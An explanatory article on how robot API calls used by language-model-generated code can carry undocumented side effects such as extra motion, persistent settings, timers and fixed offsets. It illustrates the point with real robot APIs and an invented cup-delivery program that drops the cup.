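# Hidden API Side Effects in LLM-Generated Code for Robot Control

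## How a language model controls a robot by writing code

Code-as-policy is a way of controlling a robot in which a language model writes a program for the task and the robot's computer runs it. (In robotics, a "policy" is whatever determines a robot's next action from what it senses.) The program is usually a short piece of Python. Most of its lines are application programming interface (API) calls, which run functions that the robot's software provides, such as moving the arm or detecting an object. The model receives the names of these functions and perhaps a one-line description of each, but usually not the code inside them.

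A function may do more than its description covers. For example, a function for looking at a table may also move the arm or leave the robot's speed limit changed. A program written from the description alone cannot account for these effects, so it may fail or break something even though every call in it is correct on its own.

### From instruction to motion

The name comes from *Code as Policies* (2022), by Liang, Huang and colleagues at Google. The models they used are long out of date, but their system is simple enough that each step is easy to see.

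The model first receives a prompt with two parts. The "hints" are mostly import statements, which list the available functions. The "examples" are earlier instructions, each written as a Python comment with the correct code underneath. The user's new instruction goes at the end as another comment, and the model continues the text. In one case, the prompt included an example that moved a purple bowl 0.3 units to the left. Asked to move the red block "a bit" to the right, the model wrote two lines of code. The first gets the block's position with `get_pos` and adds 0.1 to the left-right coordinate. The second passes the block's name and the new position to `put_first_on_second`, the robot's pick-and-place function.

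That prompt does not explain what `put_first_on_second` does to the robot. The model has only the name and the examples to infer it from, and this works surprisingly well. Another generated program used a function called `get_obj_bbox_xyxy`, whose output the prompt did not specify, and correctly treated the result as the corner coordinates of a box. Liang and colleagues therefore advise engineers to choose names that follow popular conventions, with prefixes such as `get_` and `set_`. But programmers also expect a `get_` function to read something without changing anything, and Python does not enforce that expectation.

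The system parses the program to find any functions that do not exist, asks the model to write them, and repeats this for any missing functions inside the new ones. It then runs a safety check that rejects code with import statements, names that begin with two underscores, or calls to `exec` and `eval`, the Python functions that run text as code. If the code passes, the system runs it using `exec` and two dictionaries. One holds the functions that the program may call, and the other starts empty and stores the program's own variables. This provides some protection by limiting which functions the program can reach, but it does not restrict what the permitted functions do once they run.

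A single call to one of these functions can set off several actions. On the tabletop robot, `put_first_on_second` moves a suction gripper above the object, lowers it until it detects contact and switches the suction on, then does the same at the target and switches the suction off. A vision model finds the object in a camera image, and the software converts the pixels into a position in space using a depth camera whose placement relative to the robot was measured beforehand. On a second robot, which draws on a whiteboard, the function `erase` takes a list of points to wipe, but it first moves the arm to an eraser at a position the programmers fixed in the code.

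More software lies below that. A generated program typically names a point where the hand should go. An inverse kinematics solver works out joint angles that would put it there, and a motion planner looks for a path. In *CaP-X* (2026), a test framework by Fu, Yu and colleagues, a single call can run the robot's controller through many updates before the next line of Python executes. In its hardest single-turn condition, the model gets low-level functions documented only by signatures (a function's name and arguments) and docstrings (short descriptions written by programmers). The lower layers also have assumptions. The planner in *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark by Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, checks whether the arm would hit itself, but not whether it would hit the table or the objects on it.

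By late 2026, the programs were usually written by coding agents, which are language models that can run their code, read the results and revise. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), by Wang, Wang and colleagues, covers 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 robots. In a sample of attempts, agents sent the robot one short batch of actions at a time in 61% of attempts where the simulation paused for them, and wrote programs in 97% of attempts where the simulation kept running. The best agent on CodeActionBench, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, succeeded in 73.3% of its attempts at 25 simulated manipulation tasks, and was free to use direct calls or programs.

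### Return values, side effects and state

An API call's *return value* is the data it hands back, such as a position or an image. A *side effect* is any change the call makes beyond returning that value, whether in the program, in the controller or in the physical world. *ChainFuzzer* (2026), which studies security flaws in agents that use several tools, uses much the same division, in which a tool takes inputs of a fixed form, returns an output object, and may have side effects on its environment. Most calls in robotics exist for their side effects, so the term should not suggest something slightly untidy there, as it does in ordinary programming. For example, a function for driving to the kitchen would be useless if it returned "done" without moving the robot.

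*Controller state* is the information the robot's software stores between calls, such as speed limits, targets, the reference frame for coordinates, and whether an object is attached to the hand. It is easy to forget because it is not written in the program or visible in the room. If one call changes the reference frame, the same coordinates in the next call refer to a different point.

A *precondition* of a call is something that must be true beforehand for the call to behave as documented. The whiteboard robot's `erase` requires the eraser to be where the programmers left it, a precondition that a user could easily miss.

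These terms fit together in a small model. Write *s* for the state before a call and *a* for its arguments. The call is then a function

(*s*, *a*) → (*s′*, *r*)

where *s′* is the state afterwards and *r* the return value. The state has three parts, *s* = (*p*, *c*, *w*), for program, controller and world. A call has a side effect whenever *s′* differs from *s*. A function that only computes something, such as the distance between two points, returns an *r* and leaves *s* as it was.

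The three parts are kept separate here because one can change without the others. In CodeActionBench, variables persist from one submitted program to the next, so an agent can reuse a position it estimated earlier. A timeout or an aborted robot action erases those variables but does not move the arm back. A variable can also persist after the thing it describes has moved. *I-PTC* (2026), which lets agents call tools from a persistent notebook-style session, lists errors from such stale variables among the risks of its design. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey by Fu, Wei and colleagues, emphasizes that physical state is not code, even though programs can sense it, estimate it and act on it.

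Robotics has long used models like this. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its simulated tasks with a transition model that takes a state and an action and gives the next state. The programs in that study also receive the full state at every step, including the position and velocity of every object. A program on a real robot rarely does. It gets *r*, and it can learn about *s′* only from what *r* includes or what further calls measure. If *r* confirms that a motion finished, the motion may still not have had its intended effect. Lyu and colleagues found failed tasks in which the robot had completed the commanded motions. In 122 of the 491 failed attempts, the robot reached the right region but did not achieve the intermediate goal there, or achieved it and then lost it. These cases seem to involve problems with grip,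 contact and placement, so they are not evidence of undocumented effects. They do show how much of *s′* can be missing from *r* even when the documentation is good.

The arrow leaves out chance and outside changes. A grasp may hold on one try and slip on the next from what looks like the same state, so a call can lead to several new states, with different probabilities. The world also changes on its own while a program runs. If a person takes the cup, the robot's state model becomes wrong, but this is not a side effect because no call caused it.

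### When a side effect is hidden

A *hidden side effect* is a real change from *s* to *s′* that even a perfectly careful reader could not derive from the program text and the documentation available to the model.

In CodeActionBench, the function `capture_motion_pair` has a documented side effect: it moves the robot's arm. It returns pictures from a wrist camera before and after a displacement, from which the agent can work out how far away an object is. The documentation describes the motion, and the agent chooses the displacement. The function's name alone could suggest pure sensing, as could that of `capture_head`, which returns a picture from the head camera. If the documentation left out the motion and the displacement had a default value, the arm's motion would be a hidden side effect, even though the robot would behave exactly as before.

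So whether an effect is hidden depends on who is reading and what information they have. An agent with the robot's source code could in principle find every effect that the source determines. Merler and colleagues tested agents that had a task description and could try things out in the simulator, with and without access to the simulator's source code. On the ten three-dimensional environments with dynamics, GPT-6 Astra's mean success rate was 65% without the source and about 86% with it, calculated from the published rates for each environment. Knowledge of effects can't be credited with all of this large gain, because access to the source also let the agents import ready-made helper functions and set the simulator to any state.

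The closest published idea to hidden side effects is probably opacity, as described in *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a benchmark of tools that agents must learn by using them. It separates "documentation opacity", where a tool behaves in a fixed and describable way but the documentation is wrong or missing, from "intrinsic opacity", where even the tool's maker could not predict every result, as with search engine rankings. Most hidden side effects in robot APIs seem to fall under documentation opacity, so adding a sentence to the documentation would expose them. The two ideas overlap only partly, because a tool can also be opaque about what it returns.

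Generated programs go wrong for other reasons, and some of these look similar from a distance:

- **A bug in the call.** *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of bugs in language-model agents, lists arguments of the wrong type or number, and functions put to a purpose they do not serve, such as a translation function used to detect sentiment. Someone who compares the program with adequate documentation can find these mistakes. The same comparison turns up nothing when the cause is a hidden side effect.
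- **An invented function.** The model may call something that the robot does not have. Python stops with an error when it reaches the call, possibly after earlier lines have already moved the robot. In a system like Code as Policies, which fills in missing functions, there is no error, but the new function's body is generated text that anyone can inspect.
- **A malicious instruction.** A user, or a piece of text that the agent reads along the way, asks for something harmful, and the program does it. The harm is in the request, and it can be perfectly plain in the code.

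A hidden side effect can occur even when the instruction is harmless, the functions are real and the arguments are valid. Some obvious remedies also fail against it. Liang and colleagues kept earlier instructions and programs in the prompt, so that a user could say "undo that" and get code that reversed the last action. Code written from that record can reverse only the changes that the record shows.

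### An invented robot and its program

The following robot, its API and its program are invented, and they will serve as the running example. The robot has a wheeled base, one arm with a two-fingered gripper, and a camera. A user asks it to bring the cup from the counter to the table, and the model writes:

```python
goto("counter")
pick("cup")
goto("table")
spot = find_free_spot("table")
place(spot)
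```

The model had one line of documentation for each function:

| Function | Documentation |
|---|---|
| `goto(location)` | Drive to the named location and stop. |
| `pick(name)` | Grasp the named object and lift it. |
| `find_free_spot(surface)` | Return a free position on the named surface. |
| `place(spot)` | Put the held object down at the given position. |

According to this documentation, `goto`, `pick` and `place` act on the world, while `find_free_spot` only queries it. The entry for `find_free_spot` describes a return value and does not mention any change to *c* or *w*, so an engineer who checked the program against the table would find nothing to correct.

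The model never sees the function bodies. Two of them matter here:

```python
def find_free_spot(surface):
    home()                      # clear the camera's view
    image = camera.capture()
    return largest_gap(image, surface)

def home():
    arm.move_to(HOME_POSE)
    gripper.open()
```

Each function makes sense on its own. The arm can block the camera, so `find_free_spot` calls `home()` to move the arm out of the way before taking the picture. `home()` already existed, perhaps as part of the robot's start-up routine, where the next task needs the arm in a known pose and the gripper open and empty. The one-line description of `find_free_spot` is accurate but incomplete. The function does return a free position, but it also changes the controller's targets for the arm and the gripper, which moves the arm and opens the fingers. The model could not have looked up these effects under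 `home()` either, because the documentation omits that function.

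## Side effects that robot API calls do not show

Real robots have calls that do similar things to the made-up `find_free_spot`. In most of the cases below, the manufacturer's manuals describe the effect, so it is hidden only from a model given just the function's name and a one-line description. In a few cases, the published description omits the effect or contradicts the code, so reading more of the manual would not help.

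### Extra motion inside a call

Boston Dynamics sells a four-legged robot, Spot, that can carry an arm on its back. A command that gives a position for the hand can also make the robot walk, although the code seems to move only the arm. *Arm Concepts*, a page of Boston Dynamics' developer manual, describes how the base moves in response to the hand after a command called FollowArm, so an arm command that sends the hand forward also makes the robot walk forward. This lets the arm reach further than it could from one place. Boston Dynamics uses it in a demonstration where Spot draws with chalk.

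The walk disrupts later calls that depend on the body's position. If the program stored a cup's position relative to the body before it sent the arm command, that position is now wrong, even though the cup has not moved. A position stored relative to the room would still be correct, and Spot's API offers both kinds of reference frame. The walk also creates a physical risk because the arm cannot avoid obstacles, and Boston Dynamics warns that a robot walking with its arm outstretched can damage whatever it walks into.

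Planning and moving often share a call as well. For CaP-X, Fu and colleagues gave their agent a list of tools for a real two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1. One of them, `goto_pose`, takes a position and an orientation, plans how to get there, and moves the arm. The name shows that the arm will move, but not that the program has no chance to check the plan first. The low-level functions for the simulated tasks split the job into `solve_ik`, which returns joint angles, and `move_to_joints`, which moves the arm to them, so a program can compare two grasps by calculation alone. Comparing them with `goto_pose` would send the arm to both, and it might block the camera or knock the object over before the real attempt.

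### Settings that outlast the call

A call that changes a setting usually returns at once with no visible effect. The setting then applies to every later call until something changes it back, which may happen many lines later or in the next program.

Spot keeps a record of whether its gripper is holding something. Boston Dynamics' example program *Setting Spot Arm grasp state and carry overrides* sets this record to "holding" without grasping anything, and the arm's later movement can depend on the record. The override is probably meant for objects that the gripper's own sensing misses. It could affect a later call to stow the arm, which folds it away for walking, because Spot will not stow the arm while it is holding something. If that check uses the same record, a forgotten override would make the stow fail even with an empty gripper. An agent might then try to bypass the check by sending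 the joint angles of the folded pose directly. Boston Dynamics permits this, but warns that nothing then prevents a held object from hitting the robot or its surroundings.

Targets can persist too. PX4 is open-source software that flies drones and drives small ground vehicles. PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* explains how an outside program can take control by sending *setpoints*, which are target values for quantities such as position, speed and heading. On ground vehicles, the setpoints form a hierarchy. A heading setpoint overrides a turn-rate setpoint, because PX4 computes the turn rate from the heading. This lets a program give one high-level target and leave the rest to the vehicle. But a program that switches from steering by heading to steering by turn rate must also send a heading of "NaN" (not a number) to clear the earlier heading. Otherwise, the line that sets the turn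 rate can be correct and still have no effect.

Collision rules are another setting of this kind. To grasp a cup, a program must tell the motion planner to ignore contact between the hand and the cup. If the program never restores the rule after putting the cup down, a later plan may move the hand into the cup.

Some functions store values that the program did not tell them to store. An arm with seven joints can usually put its hand in one position with many combinations of joint angles. `solve_ik` in CaP-X picks one of them, stores it, and starts its next search from there, presumably to avoid large swings of the arm between two nearby points. The function's docstring covers the inputs, the output and an example, but not the stored solution. `move_to_joints` does not update the stored solution either. So if a program calls `solve_ik` only to check whether a pose is reachable and then does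 not move the arm there, the next search starts from a position the arm never took. In the version for two arms, both arms share one stored solution, so a calculation for the left arm changes the starting point for the right.

This may matter little in practice, since the function repeats its search up to 15 times until the answer settles. It is still strictly a hidden side effect, in a function that looks like pure arithmetic. Fu and colleagues describe their heavy computations as stateless services, which can be true of the solver itself, but the few lines of Python around it hold state.

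### Timers that run while the program waits

The Tello is a small, cheap drone that many schools use to teach programming. According to Ryze Tech's *SDK 3.0 User Guide* (2021), it lands automatically if it receives no command for 15 seconds after finishing the last one. A program can therefore trigger a landing with `sleep(20)`, which is not a robot call. The landing is a side effect of the previous flight command, which starts the timer when it finishes.

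STEM Robotics' *Auto Land & Keep Alive*, a lesson for students, uses a 20-second wait after take-off to show a drone landing automatically. The lesson explains that the timer is there in case a program crashes and leaves the drone in the air. The landing causes a problem for the next flight command, which only works as intended if the drone is still flying.

With code-as-policy, the delay can also occur outside the program. An agent that runs a few lines, studies the result and writes the next few can easily take more than 15 seconds. Many simulated tests pause the world while the model works, but time keeps passing for a real drone.

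Calls that only read a value may also reset the timer. Ryze Tech makes an exception for the battery query that the drone's add-on controller sends automatically, which does not reset the timer, so other commands apparently do. If those include queries, a line that reads the drone's height also keeps the drone in the air, and a programmer who deleted it as useless would cause a landing.

The lesson's software includes a keep-alive function that prevents the automatic landing during long waits. This also removes some of the protection, because the keep-alive signal might continue after the rest of the program has stopped doing anything useful. STEM Robotics adds that the automatic landing sometimes fails, so programmers should not rely on it.

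PX4 is much stricter and requires the outside program to send a signal at least twice a second. The program must have done so for more than a second before PX4 will hand over control. According to PX4, the signal's purpose is to prove that the external controller is healthy. If the signal becomes too slow, PX4 waits for a set time and then leaves offboard mode. The vehicle may then land, fly back to its starting point, hold its position or do something else, depending on a parameter and on whether a manual remote control is available. Even with information about the timer, a model would need the vehicle's configuration to predict the result.

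What counts as a signal depends on how the program communicates with the vehicle. Over MAVLink, a common message format for drones, the setpoints themselves are the signal, so the program must keep sending the same position to make a drone hover. Over ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, the signal is a separate message, and the program needs to send the position only once. A program that sends one position and then waits will therefore lose control of the vehicle if it uses MAVLink, but it can work with ROS 2 if something else keeps sending the signal.

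The ROS 2 signal proves that the program is running. It also selects the level at which the program takes control, from positions down to individual motors, and disables the controllers that this level bypasses. A programmer who thought the signal was only a heartbeat could fill in the wrong field and switch off part of the flight control.

A post on the Open Robotics forum, *Offboard Control with PX4 & ROS 2 (Micro XRCE-DDS)*, describes a common beginner's mistake with this stream. The program sends the first setpoints in a loop and sleeps between them, which blocks the thread that ROS 2 needs for its other work. A language model could easily make the same mistake, because pausing in a loop is ordinary Python, but nobody seems to have measured how often models do.

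### Commands that replace others or take control

Many robot calls return before the motion ends. According to Cosys-Lab's *AirSim APIs*, the manual for a version of the AirSim drone simulator, a flight call such as `takeoffAsync()` returns an object representing the unfinished task, and the program must call `join()` on it to wait. If a generated program leaves out `join()`, it sends the next command while the drone is still carrying out the first. Robots differ in how they handle overlapping commands, and Spot's response also depends on what came before.

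A single Spot command can have parts for the legs, the arm and the gripper. Suppose a program tells the legs to stand, the arm to stow and the gripper to close, and two seconds later sends a command for the legs only. The legs start the new motion, while the arm and gripper continue with their earlier instructions. Boston Dynamics designed commands to work this way so that a program can redirect one part of the robot without repeating its instructions to the rest.

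If the previous command was a full-body command, the same leg command makes Spot fill the empty parts with safe-stop requests, so the arm and gripper get new commands that appear nowhere in the program. In the notation of the previous section, the arguments *a* are identical in both cases but the controller state *c* differs, so the resulting state *s′* differs too. A reader cannot tell from this line alone which of the two effects will occur.

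Commands that stop a robot deserve particular care because an agent is likely to use them when something has gone wrong. Boston Dynamics' short description of Spot's arm stop is that it stops the arm and holds it in place, but the longer description adds that the arm will apply minimal force to its surroundings. If the arm is halfway through opening a heavy door, it gives way and the door closes. This protects people and objects that the arm might be pressing against, but it causes a problem if the next line of code walks the robot through the doorway. Franka Robotics makes robot arms for research and industry, and its gripper software has a stop action that aborts a running action and can also end the force that the fingers still apply after a grasp. A program that called it to clean up after a successful grasp could therefore drop the object.

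Documentation may not correctly describe how a new command affects an earlier one. According to Parrot's drone manual, a new `moveTo` command takes effect immediately and cancels nothing. In *Updating MoveTo repeatedly, without stopping*, a post on Parrot's developer forum, a user reports sending an ANAFI 4K drone one such command per second and finding that each command cancelled the previous one and the drone stopped every time. This is one user's experience with one drone model, and it could reflect a bug or an old software version. But if the report is accurate, even a language model with the complete manual would have wrongly predicted smooth flight.

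A call can also interfere with a different program. To prevent accidental interference, Spot accepts movement commands only from the program that holds its *lease*, a token of ownership. According to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, `AcquireLease` gets the lease when nobody else holds it. `TakeLease` takes the lease even if another program holds it, and Boston Dynamics reserves this call for a human who knows what they are taking control from. A program must also keep confirming that it still wants the lease, or others may acquire it.

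Some code built on Boston Dynamics' API blurs the distinction between acquiring a lease and taking one. A lab tutorial by UW Robot Learning (2021) has a start-up step with the heading "Acquire Lease", but the code underneath calls `take()`, and a comment beside the call explains that it takes the lease by force. DroneDeploy, which sells software for drones and ground robots, offers a service called `acquire` that takes the lease from any other program that holds it, presumably so that start-up succeeds even when an earlier program has left a lease behind. A model relying on Boston Dynamics' own names would reasonably treat `acquire` as the call that does not take the lease by force.

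The program that takes the lease then runs normally. The failed call is in the other program, or on the tablet of the person who was driving the robot, and the first program's results may not show it. If the other program had just picked something up, the robot will not carry out that program's instructions to put the object down.

### Measurements that move the robot

Franka Robotics' C++ reference describes `homing()` as a gripper call that estimates the maximum grasping width and is necessary after a change of fingers. Someone who read only this description could think of the call as a measurement. According to the company's Python documentation, the call moves the fingers to their maximum width. If they are holding an object, they release it.

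The C++ version is also marked `const`, a programmer's promise that the function will not modify the software object it belongs to. That object may well stay the same here, but `const` covers only the program state *p*, not the fingers. Anyone who used `const` to identify the harmless functions in a robot API would wrongly include this one.

The recommended occasions for homing make this worse. Franka Robotics advises it after power-on and whenever the state of the gripper is uncertain, and the gripper's own success check can create that uncertainty. After a grasp, the software compares the distance *d* between the fingers with the width the program expected, and reports success only if

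width − ε<sub>inner</sub> < *d* < width + ε<sub>outer</sub>

Both tolerances are 5 millimetres by default. Suppose the camera estimates that a cup is 50 millimetres wide, but it is really 58. The fingers close on the cup and stop at 58 millimetres, which is outside the permitted range, so the call returns false even though the robot may well have a firm hold. An agent that read "false" as uncertainty and followed the advice to home the gripper would then drop the cup.

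A software update can add motion to a call that sounds like inspection. Sphere Drones, a reseller, describes a release of Spot's software that added a stage to SpotCheck, an existing diagnostic routine on the robot's tablet controller. If the robot has an arm, the routine now ends by opening and closing the gripper to recalibrate it. The routine kept its name, and a description that was complete before the release would now be missing this motion.

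The invented function `find_free_spot` is another example, and it meets a real need. In one of the simulated tasks in CaP-X, the agent wrote a program to recover from a failed grasp. The program opens the gripper, moves the arm to a home position so that the gripper will not block the view, and takes a new picture. `find_free_spot` performs the same steps, but the agent wrote them as separate lines, so anyone who reads the program can see that the gripper opens and can ask whether it was empty.

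### Fixed quantities behind a name

The tools for the AgiBot G1 include several whose size or outcome the designers settled in advance. Four of them show how differently a name can deal with this:

| Tool | Description in the list | What the description fixes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `go_forward` | Move forward 1 meter | Fixes the distance |
| `turn_left_45_degrees` | Turn left 45 degrees | Fixes the angle |
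| `goto_planar_position` | Plan and execute a planar motion to a position, with no yaw requirement | Leaves the final yaw (rotation about the vertical axis) open |
| `close_gripper` | Closes the gripper | Leaves the force and the final width open |

The turn function's name includes its angle, but the distance for `go_forward` appears only in its description. A model given only the name might treat the call as a short step, or repeat it three times to cover 30 centimetres. The description reveals the distance, but the program still cannot set it to half a metre. If the table is 60 centimetres away, the call is no use, and the robot needs another way to get within reach before a planned grasp. An advantage of fixed steps is that the model has no distance or angle to get wrong.

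A return value can also include a fixed quantity. This is not a side effect, because the call changes nothing, but the quantity affects the robot's next motion. `plan_grasp` in CaP-X takes a depth image and returns possible positions for the hand. According to its docstring, it does not apply any offset for the tool centre point (the point between the fingertips), and the caller should apply one if necessary. But the code moves every grasp 12 centimetres along the gripper's own axis before returning it. `solve_ik` then moves the target back by 10.7 centimetres, which its docstring does not mention either.

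The two shifts nearly cancel, leaving 1.3 centimetres, so a program that passes the output of one function straight to the other works. This is probably why the discrepancy could remain. A program that followed the docstring and applied its own offset of about the same size would put the fingers roughly 10 centimetres too far forward or too far back.

Spot's arm has a comparable constant, which Boston Dynamics does document. Unless the program specifies another tool, a position for the hand refers to a point 19.557 centimetres in front of the wrist. This is convenient for ordinary grasping, but if the hand is holding a stick or a sensor, the program has to specify its length. Otherwise the arm will move the default point to the given coordinates instead of the tip of the tool.

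An API call can also hard-code how long an action runs. In CaP-X's simulated tasks, `open_gripper` and `close_gripper` set a target for the fingers, advance the simulation by exactly 30 steps, and return nothing. If the fingers needed longer to close, a lift command on the next line would start before they had finished.

In other APIs, one value decides which of two actions a call performs. The standard gripper command in Franka Robotics' ROS software takes a width and a maximum effort. If the effort is above zero, the gripper tries to grasp an object of that width, but if it is zero, the gripper only moves its fingers to that width. Generated code that set the effort to zero for a gentle grasp would therefore not attempt one, and a later lift might leave the object behind. Omitting a value can also change what a robot does. A fixed-wing aircraft running PX4 flies in a flower-like pattern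 if its MAVLink position messages lack the few bits that specify whether the target is for take-off, landing, circling and so on.

### Why engineers bundle effects into calls

Most of these designs are reasonable. The landing timer prevents crashes, the bundled motion clears the camera's view, and the fixed offset means programmers don't have to measure the hand. They let programmers write shorter code that works in the usual case, but bundling extra behavior into a call also makes it harder to predict what the program will do in unusual situations.

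Suppose a call *f* runs the steps *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₙ in order, taking the state from *s* to *s*₁, then *s*₂, and finally *s*ₙ. For *f* to work, each step's precondition must hold in the state left by the previous step. The side effects of *f* are all the changes its steps make that no later step reverses. The states in between are not visible to the program. For example, `find_free_spot` calls `home()`, which opens the gripper, and this is safe only if the gripper is empty. The whole call therefore has an unintended requirement that the gripper be empty, even though finding a free spot on a table does not involve the gripper.

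There are good reasons to accept this drawback, especially for language models. Fu and colleagues found that success rates rise as the functions become more high-level. They attribute this to the smaller number of choices, which lets the model concentrate on the order of the steps. But they also point to a loss of flexibility, since fixed functions cannot express some useful behaviour, such as trying a second vision method when the first fails. High-level functions, they argue, also conceal how weak a model is at the detailed work. One can add that such functions give the model less chance of working out the state the robot will be in after each line.

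Breaking everything into small calls would not remove the problem. `solve_ik` is about as low-level as the functions in CaP-X get, and it has a stored solution and an offset that its docstring leaves out. Using small calls also means the model has to write more code, which it can get wrong. When Fu and colleagues left out the helper functions for converting positions and rotations, the models nearly always wrote their own and occasionally made mistakes. Bundling calls can also protect a program from a side effect that would otherwise cause problems. Most PX4 developers, for example, use a library that manages the connection and the messages for them.

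Models also create their own bundles. In one CaP-X program, the generated function `pick_object` has a docstring about planning and executing a grasp, and its body opens the gripper before it moves. This effect is visible because the body is in the program, but it would become hidden if someone saved the function to a library and later showed another model only the docstring. CaP-Agent0, the agent that Fu and colleagues built, has a library of nine functions taken from successful programs. They include coordinate conversions and a filter for choosing grasps. Such calculations carry little risk of hidden side effects because they don't move anything.

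The risk would grow with libraries of larger functions. Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, expect code to reach its potential in robotics through comprehensive libraries that combine perception and action. `find_free_spot` is such a function. Engineers can keep these functions and make them much easier to reason about by describing the action as well as the result. This took two words for `go_forward`, "1 meter", and `find_free_spot` would need one more sentence: "Moves the arm to its home position and opens the gripper."

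## How correct calls combine into a program that fails

Each of the five calls in the invented cup program works as documented, but together they make the robot drop the cup on the floor, and the program reports that the delivery succeeded.

### The cup program line by line

Following the program to its end requires the body of `place` as well as those of `find_free_spot` and `home`:

```python
def place(spot):
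    arm.move_to(spot)
    gripper.open()
    controller.held = None
    return gripper.is_open()
```

`pick` stores the object's name in `controller.held` after the fingers close, and only `place` clears it. The table shows the state after each line.

| Line | According to the documentation | In the controller | In the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| `goto("counter")` | Robot at the counter | Base target: counter. Held: nothing | Robot at the counter, cup on the counter |
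| `pick("cup")` | Cup in the hand | Gripper: closed. Held: cup | Cup in the hand |
| `goto("table")` | Robot at the table, cup in the hand | Base target: table. Gripper: closed. Held: cup | Robot at the table, cup in the hand |
| `spot = find_free_spot("table")` | As before, with a position stored in `spot` | Arm target: home pose. Gripper: open. Held: cup | Arm at its home pose, hand empty, cup on the floor |
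| `place(spot)` | Cup on the table | Arm target: `spot`. Gripper: open. Held: nothing | Empty hand at the table, cup on the floor |

The columns agree until the fourth line, where `find_free_spot` moves the arm to its home pose and opens the fingers, dropping the cup. The controller now records both an open gripper and a held cup. These cannot both be right, but no code compares them. Even if `place` began by checking the `held` record, the check would pass.

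`place` moves an empty gripper to the table and opens fingers that are already open. It returns `True` because it checks only that the gripper is open. An engineer would probably write that check to catch a jammed gripper, but it passes whether the gripper has just released a cup or was empty all along.

`place` also sets `held` to nothing, which is now correct, so the controller ends in the same state as after a successful delivery. An agent that read the return value and then queried the controller would find nothing wrong and would tell the user that the cup is on the table.

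One repair is to look for the free spot before picking up the cup:

```python
goto("table")
spot = find_free_spot("table")
goto("counter")
pick("cup")
goto("table")
place(spot)
```

The gripper is now empty when `home()` opens it, so the cup reaches the table, though the robot has to make one extra drive. But the new order depends on another detail the documentation omits, which is whether `find_free_spot` returns a position relative to the robot's body. If it does, the two drives that follow may make that position wrong.

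### When the order of calls matters

Write *R*(*f*) for the parts of the state that a call *f* reads and *W*(*f*) for the parts that it changes. If *f* and *g* are neighbours in a program and neither uses the other's return value, swapping them cannot change the outcome as long as

*W*(*f*) ∩ *R*(*g*) = ∅, *R*(*f*) ∩ *W*(*g*) = ∅ and *W*(*f*) ∩ *W*(*g*) = ∅.

In words, neither call changes anything that the other reads or changes. According to its documentation, `find_free_spot` changes nothing, so its *W* is empty. It reads the state of the table, which picking up a cup from the counter does not affect. The documentation therefore implies that the search for a spot can come before or after the pick. A model that relied on the documentation would probably generate the order in the original program, which saves a drive. In reality, both calls change the gripper and the position of whatever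 is in it.

The condition only identifies pairs that need a closer look, since an overlap can be harmless. `pick` and `place` are meant to overlap, because `place` puts down the cup that `pick` picked up. `find_free_spot` and `place` both open the gripper, and the second opening does no harm by itself.

A program with *n* calls has at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of calls that can interact, which is 10 for the cup program, 190 for a program with 20 calls and 1,225 for one with 50. Most pairs in a real program probably share nothing important, but if the documentation leaves out some of the changes that calls make, an engineer cannot tell from it which pairs to ignore. Some failures also involve more than two calls. The cup falls because of `pick` and `find_free_spot`, but the false report of success requires `place` as well.

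Tests of single functions would miss this. A test of `home()` would start with an empty gripper, because that is how the start-up routine uses it. A test of `find_free_spot` would put some plates on a table and compare the returned position with the real gap. A test of `place` would start with an object in the gripper. All three tests would pass, and together they would run every line of the three functions. But none of them would search for a free spot while the gripper holds an object, and the documentation gives no reason to test that case.

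Testing every starting state is not practical. Even ten relevant settings of the controller and the world, with two values each, would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 starting states for each function, and real positions and forces have far more than two values. A test of the whole program would find the fault quickly if somebody checked the cup. In ordinary software, that test would also protect later runs of the same program, but with code-as-policy the model may write a new program for the next request, with the same calls in a different order.

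### Branches, loops and saved functions

The cup program runs straight from top to bottom. In a longer program, the harmful order may occur only on some runs. Suppose the user wants several cups moved, and the model writes a loop that looks for a new spot only when the old one is taken:

```python
for cup in cups:
    goto("counter")
    pick(cup)
    goto("table")
    if not is_free(spot):
        spot = find_free_spot("table")
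    place(spot)
```

If `spot` starts as a free position and `is_free` only looks, the first cup arrives safely. The spot is then taken, so `find_free_spot` runs while the robot is holding the second cup, and the robot drops the cup. The new spot stays empty, so the third cup arrives safely, the fourth falls, and the robot continues to drop every second cup. A test with one cup would pass, and an engineer who saw the robot drop half the cups might well suspect a worn gripper.

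Fu and colleagues' example CaP-X program for recovering from a failed grasp has a branch with a similar risk. The branch opens the gripper and tries again if the cube is too low, if the vision model cannot find it, or if the depth image has no valid readings for it. The program would therefore let go of a cube it was holding if the hand hid the cube from view. This may never have happened. The call to `open_gripper()` is visible in the code, but a reader has to follow the branch to see when it runs.

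Saved functions hide such lines. *Triple-S* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) automatically turns working programs into saved functions. One language model breaks the user's instruction into small tasks, and a second writes code for them using similar stored examples. If the code succeeds, a third wraps it in a new API function and writes an example that uses the function, and another model checks the result. The system started with three actions (pick, place and move) and two queries. From these it built functions such as `stack_object_on_object()`, which later programs can call in a single line.

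Jia and colleagues decide whether code succeeded by comparing the final state with a target. If *S*ᵢ is the final state of object *i*, *G*ᵢ is its target state and *E*<sub>grip</sub> is the error in the gripper's state, the code passes when

Σᵢ ‖*S*ᵢ − *G*ᵢ‖ + *E*<sub>grip</sub> ≤ ε

for a small threshold ε. This test would catch the fallen cup, because the cup would be far from its target. It would not catch a change to anything outside the sum. A program that lowered the arm's speed limit for a full cup and never restored it would pass, and the new function would then slow the robot down every time a later program called it.

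The saved functions helped, though. On 100 simulated tasks, the success rate was 76.5% without updates to the library, 80.5% when the system added new examples, and 89% when it also deleted the old examples that the new ones replaced. Jia and colleagues explain that the old examples led the model to reuse the old sequences of calls. But those sequences also showed what the robot does at each step, which the new function's name and description may not.

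Functions that the system built in simulation also ran on a real arm. The depth camera took one image per task, and the software used the state of the gripper to infer where each placed block was. This kept the robot moving, but it has the same weakness as `place`. If a block slipped out on the way, the software would presumably still record it where the gripper opened.

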